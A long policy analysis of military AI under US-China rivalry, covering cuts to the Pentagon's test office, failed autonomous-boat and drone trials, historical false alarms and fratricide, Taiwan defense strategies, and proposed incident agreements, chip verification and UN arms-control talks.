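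Racing is only one reason AI systems go into service with gaps in their testing. The Pentagon's research and engineering office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components are difficult to test comprehensively and that the methods for doing so are still emerging. A military with no rivals would have the same difficulty, but it could wait for better methods.

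### Cuts to the test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to get an independent judgment of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within seven days. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled.

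GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the auditors who work for Congress, found that the office had recovered only partly, to 45 civilian positions by January 2026. The recovery was uneven:

| Civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
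| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The office also closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Remaining staff told GAO they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

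The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The drop overstates the loss of oversight, because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. The office decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

The gap in oversight is bigger for fast-track programs. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programs in the "middle tier", a procedure that lets the armed services skip some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. Its staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. GAO concluded that the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented weaknesses, but it did not identify a weapon where this had happened. Congress had asked the office to report on the effects of the reorganization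 within 60 days of passing the 2026 appropriations act, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

The evidence that competition caused the cuts is mixed. Hegseth named no rival in the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He cited redundant work, bureaucracy and savings of more than $300 million a year, reasons a cost-cutting government might give in any period. But he also complained that the office's unnecessary functions affected the military's ability to deploy weapons rapidly. That November he said at the National War College that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He was willing to accept more failures in development if troops got useful weapons sooner. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, had earlier called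 the cuts "reckless and damaging".

The test office's own results give little support to the idea that its scrutiny was redundant. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it compared its findings with those of the previous nine years:

| Finding | Fiscal 2016–2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in combat conditions | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Suitable (reliable, available and safe enough to use) | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
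| Able to survive attack | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Survivability improved, but effectiveness and suitability fell. With so few systems, the drop in effectiveness could easily be chance. If the true rate were still 53 percent, four or fewer successes out of 11 would happen in about one year in five. The drop in suitability is harder to dismiss, since a result that bad would happen by chance only about 6 percent of the time.

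These figures show that operational testers regularly find serious problems in weapons that have already been through years of development. They cannot show the effect of the 2025 cuts, because most of the systems were in development long before then and few are AI weapons. DOT&E rated 62 percent of the tests fully adequate, about the same as in earlier years. But in 10 of its 28 system reports, it could not judge some aspect of performance because early trials or early fielding had produced too little data.

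### Failures in trials

The most vivid failures have involved autonomous boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat had stalled during a naval test off California the month before, and another had run into it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks before that test, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, whose captain had to be rescued from the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. The Pentagon paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

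Two Altius drones built by Anduril, an American defense technology company, also crashed during Air Force tests in November 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. One fell 2.4 kilometers. In a naval exercise in May 2025, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software stopped automatically because they were not following their instructions. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* also reports that a small uncrewed helicopter crashed in Germany in January 2025. Anduril replied that its frequent failures in trials are how it finds and fixes faults.

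The company has a point, since a trial in which nothing ever fails is probably too easy. The boats that stopped may even have been doing what a safe system should do when it cannot follow an order. The failures would be evidence of harmful haste if the Pentagon had bought the systems in quantity before correcting them, and there are signs that it did so with the boats. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which made boats involved in both accidents and was producing dozens a month. At 30 a month, a fault that takes six months to find ends up in 180 boats. A software fault may be cheap to correct in all of them, but an engine or steering fault would probably cost more.

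The Pentagon was moving fast largely because of competition with China. American commanders wanted swarms of sea drones to hinder a Chinese crossing of the Taiwan Strait, and in 2023 the Pentagon started a $1 billion program called Replicator to get thousands of drones quickly. But the Navy had also chosen a harder task than Ukraine, whose sea drones cost about $250,000 each and are mostly steered remotely by people. The Navy wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command.

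Private companies have their own reasons to shorten trials. Anduril said it could "leapfrog" parts of the testing process by flying its new drone wingman, an uncrewed jet meant to accompany fighters, semiautonomously from the start (Losey, 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). General Atomics was developing a competing aircraft, so Anduril had reason to hurry regardless of what China was doing.

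### Who may set limits on use

A developer sometimes knows about weaknesses in its AI that the buyer's testers have not found, and it can forbid the uses it considers unsafe. Hegseth's requirement that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" removes that safeguard.

The AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under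 a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

This dispute is more about authority than testing, and elected governments have good reasons not to let a supplier decide how they fight. But other suppliers may now be slower to object when they doubt that a model is ready for a military task.

### The false alarm of 1983

The Soviet satellites that reported an American missile attack on September 26, 1983, may be an example of a race producing an unreliable system. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a missile's exhaust would stand out against the darkness of space. Shortly after the autumn equinox, the sun and a satellite lined up with high clouds near a missile field, and the software mistook sunlight reflected off the clouds for the exhaust of five missiles. Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that a real attack would begin with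 so few.

Petrov later said that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service in response to a similar American one, which supports the view that competition caused the weakness. But the first test satellite went into orbit in 1972 and the system did not begin regular duty until 1982, so its designers had a decade to find problems. They had chosen the shallow angle partly because Soviet sensors could not reliably pick out a missile against the bright surface of the Earth. The alignment that caused the alarm was rare, so a longer trial might have missed it.

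Competition therefore explains why the Soviets wanted the system and perhaps why they relied on it so soon, but weak electronics and an unusual reflection caused the error. Afterward, engineers changed the software and added satellites in a different orbit to provide a cross-check. More independent sources of warning would have helped in 1983 even if nobody had foreseen the reflection.

### The Patriot shootdowns

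American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23 one destroyed a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. On April 2 another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. A British inquiry found that the Patriot software's criteria were too broad, which led it to classify the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably failed, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide.

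It is hard to blame an arms race for this. The Army had operated Patriot since the 1980s, and Iraq was not competing with the United States in missile defense. Fear of Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive quickly, did encourage the Army to let the system work largely automatically. But the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reported that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the military had not fixed it.

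So testing had found the weakness, but the institution had failed to act on it. Such findings are harder to ignore when an independent office reports them to Congress, which is why cutting that office is worrying even if the armed services keep running their own trials.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, so even a small error rate was dangerous. Software that wrongly identified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a threat would do so about four times, but a tester who watched 1,000 flights would probably see no errors.

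### What militaries gain by fielding sooner

Militaries have strong reasons to want weapons that work, and competition can strengthen those reasons. The Pentagon chooses small attack drones through trials called Gauntlets, in which manufacturers compete, so a company whose drones keep crashing will sell fewer of them. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

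This method is good at exposing frequent failures but worse at exposing rare ones. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights would still affect about six drones if each of the 60,000 flew once. For most drones that would mean six wasted aircraft, but if the drones select their own targets, it could mean six attacks on the wrong people.

Slow testing also leads to deaths. Suppose a device that stops enemy drones would save 10 lives a month in a war, and further trials would take six months. Waiting for the trials would mean 60 more deaths. If a hidden fault would kill 200 people, the trials are worth the delay only if they have more than a 30 percent chance of preventing those deaths. Hegseth's instruction to treat risks as if the country were at war makes sense for such a device when troops are already under fire. For a weapon intended for a possible war over Taiwan, the delay leads to deaths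 only if the war starts during those six months, but an undiscovered fault could still kill people in a war that starts years later.

Combat in Ukraine has exposed faults that American trials can miss. Ukrainian troops discovered that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty* quotes a Reuters investigation that found a gap between the company's "claims of battlefield readiness" and how some of its drones performed. American test ranges cannot easily reproduce such conditions, and DOT&E wants more transmitters to simulate the dense signals of a modern battlefield. It also plans to use data from new systems' early use in the field.

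Field use can replace some trials, mainly for cheap weapons that fail often and visibly. It is a weaker substitute for testing software that advises commanders in a confrontation between nuclear powers, because such confrontations are rare and failure in one is too dangerous a way to learn. A system could perform well for years in Ukraine without encountering Chinese software or having to assess whether a Chinese military alert was defensive.

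Testing can also become faster without becoming weaker. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes a GAO study that compared the Pentagon's policies with leading practices in product development. These include involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital copies of a system, and collecting user feedback throughout. GAO found that Pentagon policies did not fully follow these practices and made 13 recommendations. Such methods would suit Hegseth's wish for speed, but early and repeated testing needs people, and the test office has far fewer than it had in early 2025.

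### Testing in China

China publishes nothing comparable to the American test office's annual report, so outsiders cannot compare the two countries' failure rates. When Xi called for more uncrewed and intelligent technology in July 2026, he also asked for rigorous trials. That request suggests that Chinese leaders see testing as necessary for catching up. It may also mean that Xi was dissatisfied with the military's existing trials.

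The Chinese specialists Bresnick cites complained about a lack of common testing standards, which would be one reason for dissatisfaction. Another could be the fear Lim describes among officers, since an officer who fears for his career may report a failed trial as a success. Even a thorough testing program would then give commanders false confidence. No public evidence shows how often officers misreport trials in this way.

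American planners who cannot see Chinese trials may assume that China is skipping them and decide they must too. Chinese planners have to guess less, because Hegseth has published his view of testing. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team cuts its precautions because of what it expects its rival to do. A country that wants to keep testing carefully could therefore benefit from showing its rival that it tests carefully, if it can do this without revealing how its weapons work.

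## Whether a more limited aim would be safer

A government that worries about provoking its rival can aim for less than overmatch. It can also agree with the rival on rules that make misunderstanding less likely while continuing to compete. Taiwan is the natural test of a more limited aim, because recent American strategies have called for both overmatch and denial there.

### Two ways to defend Taiwan

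A Chinese invasion fleet would have to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest point. Under a denial strategy, Taiwan and the United States would need to sink enough transports to make the landing fail. Overmatch would require them to win the larger contest, including against the missiles, aircraft and headquarters on the mainland that support the invasion.

| | Denial | Overmatch |
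|---|---|---|
| **Main weapons** | Short-range drones, sea mines, mobile anti-ship missiles | Long-range missiles, stealth bombers, cyberattacks |
| **What the AI has to do** | Recognize ships despite jamming and decoys, and share out targets | Track missile launchers across China, locate commanders, plan thousands of strikes |
| **Targets on the mainland** | Few, apart from ports where the fleet loads | Command posts, airfields, radars and missile bases |
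| **What China could observe** | The range, number and location of the weapons | The long-range weapons, but not the targets in the software |

Denial needs AI that works close to the target. China would probably jam the links between drones and their operators, so a drone would have to tell a transport from a fishing boat on its own. A mine needs similar software to let a ferry pass and wait for a landing ship. The drones also have to coordinate. If 100 drones each chose one of 50 ships at random, about seven ships would escape attack, but coordinated drones could send two to every ship.

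Denial also leaves people more time to make decisions. A transport moving at 28 kilometers an hour takes more than four hours to cross the narrowest part of the strait, so officers have time to confirm that an invasion is under way before they release the drones. A mobile missile launcher can drive away within minutes, which gives the side hunting it a much stronger reason to let software decide.

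An attacker who struck China's missile bases to destroy only conventional missiles might destroy nuclear ones too, because the DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. Chinese leaders would not know whether the United States was defending Taiwan or trying to disarm China.

China would have less reason to strike first if American forces could do less damage in a surprise attack. Suppose China would lose 80 units in a war if it struck first. If American forces could do 160 units of damage in a surprise attack, China would have a reason to strike first once it put the chance of such an attack above 50 percent. If they could do only 85, the threshold would be 94 percent. But denial forces also have to be hard to destroy, because keeping thousands of drones in two warehouses would tempt China to bomb the warehouses on the first day.

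Some evidence suggests that denial could succeed. In a CSIS wargame published in 2023, Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham simulated a Chinese invasion 24 times. The invasion failed in most runs, though the United States and its allies usually lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. They advised the Pentagon not to plan on striking the mainland, because a president might forbid it for fear of nuclear escalation. However, the American players relied heavily on bombers carrying long-range anti-ship missiles, and bombers can also attack the mainland.

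### Whether China could tell the difference

Range is the easiest limit for China to observe. A drone that can fly 100 kilometers could cover most of the strait from Taiwan's coast without reaching the mainland. It could still reach the mainland from a ship or from Kinmen, a Taiwanese island a few kilometers off the Chinese coast, so where it is launched from matters too.

The purpose of actual purchases is less clear. In 2024 the United States approved the sale of 291 Altius drones to Taiwan. The drones have an advertised range of about 440 kilometers, so Taiwan could use them against an invasion fleet or against radars well inside China. Switching from ships to radars might require only a software update that adds radars to the list of targets. Planning software could also assign missiles to headquarters as easily as it assigns drones to ships.

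The new drones would also join the bombers and long-range missiles that the United States already owns. To show that its aim was limited, the United States would have to give something up, such as software for tracking China's nuclear launchers, but China would have no way to check that it had done so.

Even if China could tell the difference, denial would reassure its leaders only about the safety of their forces and the territory they already control. They consider Taiwan part of China, so a force that makes an invasion impossible would still block one of their aims. It might also convince them that they are permanently losing the island, which would make waiting look worse. Denial would therefore do more to calm China's leaders if they mainly fear attack than if they are determined to take Taiwan.

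### Whether denial would deter

China could blockade Taiwan or bombard it with missiles without landing troops, and drones that sink landing ships would not reopen Taiwan's ports or stop the missiles. A failed invasion would also leave China's missile force intact, so China could rebuild its fleet and try again. Supporters of overmatch can argue that only a threat to forces on the mainland deals with these dangers.

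The rival in the earlier example valued victory at 10, defeat at −10 and waiting at −6, so attacking made sense whenever its chance of victory was above 20 percent. Denial deters this rival if it pushes that chance below 20 percent. Overmatch can also make defeat worse. If the United States could destroy so much on the mainland that China valued defeat at −20, attacking would make sense for China only if its chance of victory was above 47 percent.

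Deep strikes could therefore deter an attack that denial would not, by making defeat more damaging for China. But China would also fear suffering that damage in a surprise attack, so the threat that discourages an invasion also gives it more reason to strike first in a crisis. The choice depends on whether the main danger is that China attacks out of ambition, which favors deep strikes, or out of fear, which favors denial.

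Denial can help against a blockade without threatening the Chinese mainland, because Taiwan can store fuel and food and its allies can escort merchant ships. Those preparations are expensive, and a blockade might still succeed if Taiwan ran out of supplies before China ended it. Denial also requires factories that can replace drones faster than China destroys them. In the war that Lyons and colleagues imagined, the United States could not do this and lost.

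### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The United States could also try to reduce the danger without changing its forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz recommends confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of an unintended war by sharing information, agreeing on rules of conduct or allowing observers. These measures are usually less formal than arms control treaties.

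One of his proposals is an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, stop pointing guns and missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks, and signal what they were about to do. They also met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships, and Horowitz thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

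Under his version, countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify each other of accidents involving those systems. Suppose an American drone rams a Chinese patrol boat, and Chinese officers think there is a 30 percent chance that it was deliberate. They believe the United States would promptly report 90 percent of real accidents but would falsely report 30 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents.

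| What China hears | Chance that the attack was deliberate |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| The United States reports an accident | 12.5% |
| The United States stays silent | 75% |

A report is reassuring in this example because China expects the United States to tell the truth more often than not. If the United States would also call 90 percent of its attacks accidents, a report would leave China's estimate at 30 percent. The agreement also makes silence more alarming, which is a problem if the Americans are silent only because they don't yet know what their drone has done.

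A government could cheat by describing an attack as a malfunction. It could also hide how autonomous a weapon is, since nobody can observe this directly. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. Information about accidents might also help a rival improve its own weapons. Horowitz would like governments to share methods that make weapons safer without making them more capable, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons, but he says it is not clear how that could work for AI.

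No government has adopted the proposal. Horowitz suggests building on existing American and Chinese talks about incidents at sea, but those talks have stopped when the two countries most needed them. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defense minister also declined a call from his American counterpart.

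### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise, without being legally bound, to test military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

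These promises address the fear that a rival is skipping trials, which can lead a government to shorten its own. Sixty countries have endorsed the declaration, according to Horowitz, but China and Russia have not, so it has little effect on the competition between the United States and China.

The declaration is also easy to evade, because each government judges whether its own testing is good enough and nobody inspects the results. Hegseth listed testing as a "blocker" and shrank the Pentagon's test office without withdrawing American support for the declaration. A Chinese planner will probably learn more from those decisions than from the endorsement.

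### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments.

If Chinese leaders believe the statement, they have less reason to fear that a software error will launch American missiles. In Schelling's terms, the statement makes an unintended attack less likely and so reduces the pressure to preempt one. It doesn't address deliberate attacks or the use of AI in the sensors and software that inform a president. A person with three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is still in control in the two presidents' sense.

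Outsiders cannot see who or what makes the final decision in a launch system. A government could keep a person in the system in peacetime and install software that removes the person in a crisis, much as Soviet leaders planned to switch on Perimeter only when they feared an attack. Horowitz notes that countries that doubt they could retaliate are the most tempted to do this, and that they may refuse agreements to keep a person in the system because they fear losing their leaders before anyone can give an order. Countries confident that they could retaliate are therefore easier to persuade, but they are also less tempted to remove the person.

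### Checking software and chips

Verification means checking that a country keeps its promises without relying on its word. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 missile treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors used a detector that experts had built to distinguish them by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

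No such measurement can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Researchers are learning to trace what happens inside a neural network, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think these methods are mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. They doubt the time has come for AI arms control and see confidence-building measures as a better start.

Other researchers would check the chips instead of the software, since the largest AI models need thousands of them. Governments could require chips to have features such as these:

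- **Location checks.** A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometers away.
- **Records of use.** Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the training.
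- **Licenses.** A chip could run at full speed only while it held a current digital license, which a country might lose by breaking an agreement.

Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. If a country secretly used 500 of its 10,000 declared chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who checked 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 500. A worried rival could then base its estimate of the project on measurement instead of assuming the worst.

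But the inspectors would find nothing if the 500 chips were in a data center that the country had never declared. An engineer might also extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to answer the server from somewhere else. The biggest gap for Taiwan is that rules written for data centers would not cover small drones, which run on modest computers. Chip records might help with the large models that plan campaigns, though a record of training would not show which targets an officer later gave the model.

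No agreement between the United States and China uses such features, and China is suspicious of them. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in a chip the company sold there. Built-in controls on American chips would also matter less if China used its own chips. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build replacements, as Lawder and Chiacu reported.

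### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

On September 20, 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. He kept American chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

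*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical descriptions side by side. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

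The channel could do some of what Horowitz wants from an incidents agreement, but its use for military accidents is uncertain. As of mid-November, the two governments had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning about a runaway drone has to reach a commander within minutes, and a channel between economic officials, designed for commercial AI models, might be too slow.

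After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, which goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that Bessent's public account is the main evidence for the agreement and that neither government has explained how it would work.

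Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would require almost nothing new. An American commander who sends out a thousand drones has personally launched the operation, even if the drones choose every target. The Chinese military already insists publicly that commanders make the final decisions. Planners in either country would therefore learn little from such an agreement about how the other side's weapons will behave.

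The two presidents still disagreed about wider rules at the Shenzhen summit. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The United Nations

Most countries want limits on autonomous weapons. In one General Assembly vote, 163 states supported a resolution on them (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The United States voted for resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024 but against one in 2025.

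In December 2024 the General Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, which asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. A year later it adopted another, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with the support of well over 100 countries. The United States and Russia voted against it, even though American policy already required human control of nuclear decisions. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, so a worried rival can learn from the votes which governments support a rule, but not whether any will obey it.

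Binding rules could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the week, 98 countries supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

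*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the text on the final night. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate" an agreement that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both terms. By half past three, the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions. Løvold says the United States had also worked to weaken the text.

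Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members ended the talks by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not promise that it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did in 1997 when they banned antipersonnel land mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the treaty might slow the spread of such weapons to other countries, but it would not give Chinese and American planners any new reason to trust each other.

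### Whether a lead has to come first

Supporters of superiority can reply that a rival has no reason to accept limits while it still hopes to win the race. On this view, the United States should show that it is ahead before it negotiates. They have a good example in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Nixon's officials argued that the Soviet Union agreed to limits partly because the United States had started building a more advanced system. The treaties of 1987 and 1990 also followed an American lead, though they depended on Gorbachev as well.

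The order of events in 2026 fits this argument too. The United States used AI throughout its campaign against Iran, and Xi agreed to an incident channel later that year. But he had already accepted human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, and the United States proposed the channel.

The longer record is less favorable. In Fujimoto and Benz's history of nuclear policy, the United States used its large early advantage to build more weapons, and the major arms control treaties came after the Soviet Union had caught up. The Incidents at Sea Agreement followed a similar pattern. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, while its navy was expanding rapidly. By then each navy could endanger the other, so both had a reason to want rules.

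A lead can even make agreement harder by giving the leading country more to lose. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. Russia, which is far behind, also resisted binding rules in Geneva, so a weaker rival will not necessarily accept limits.

So far, the United States and China have accepted only measures that require very little sacrifice. They can keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and open an incident channel without giving up any drones. For a lead to produce stronger limits, the United States would have to offer part of it in exchange, and in 2026 it kept export controls, the most obvious concession it could offer, out of the talks.
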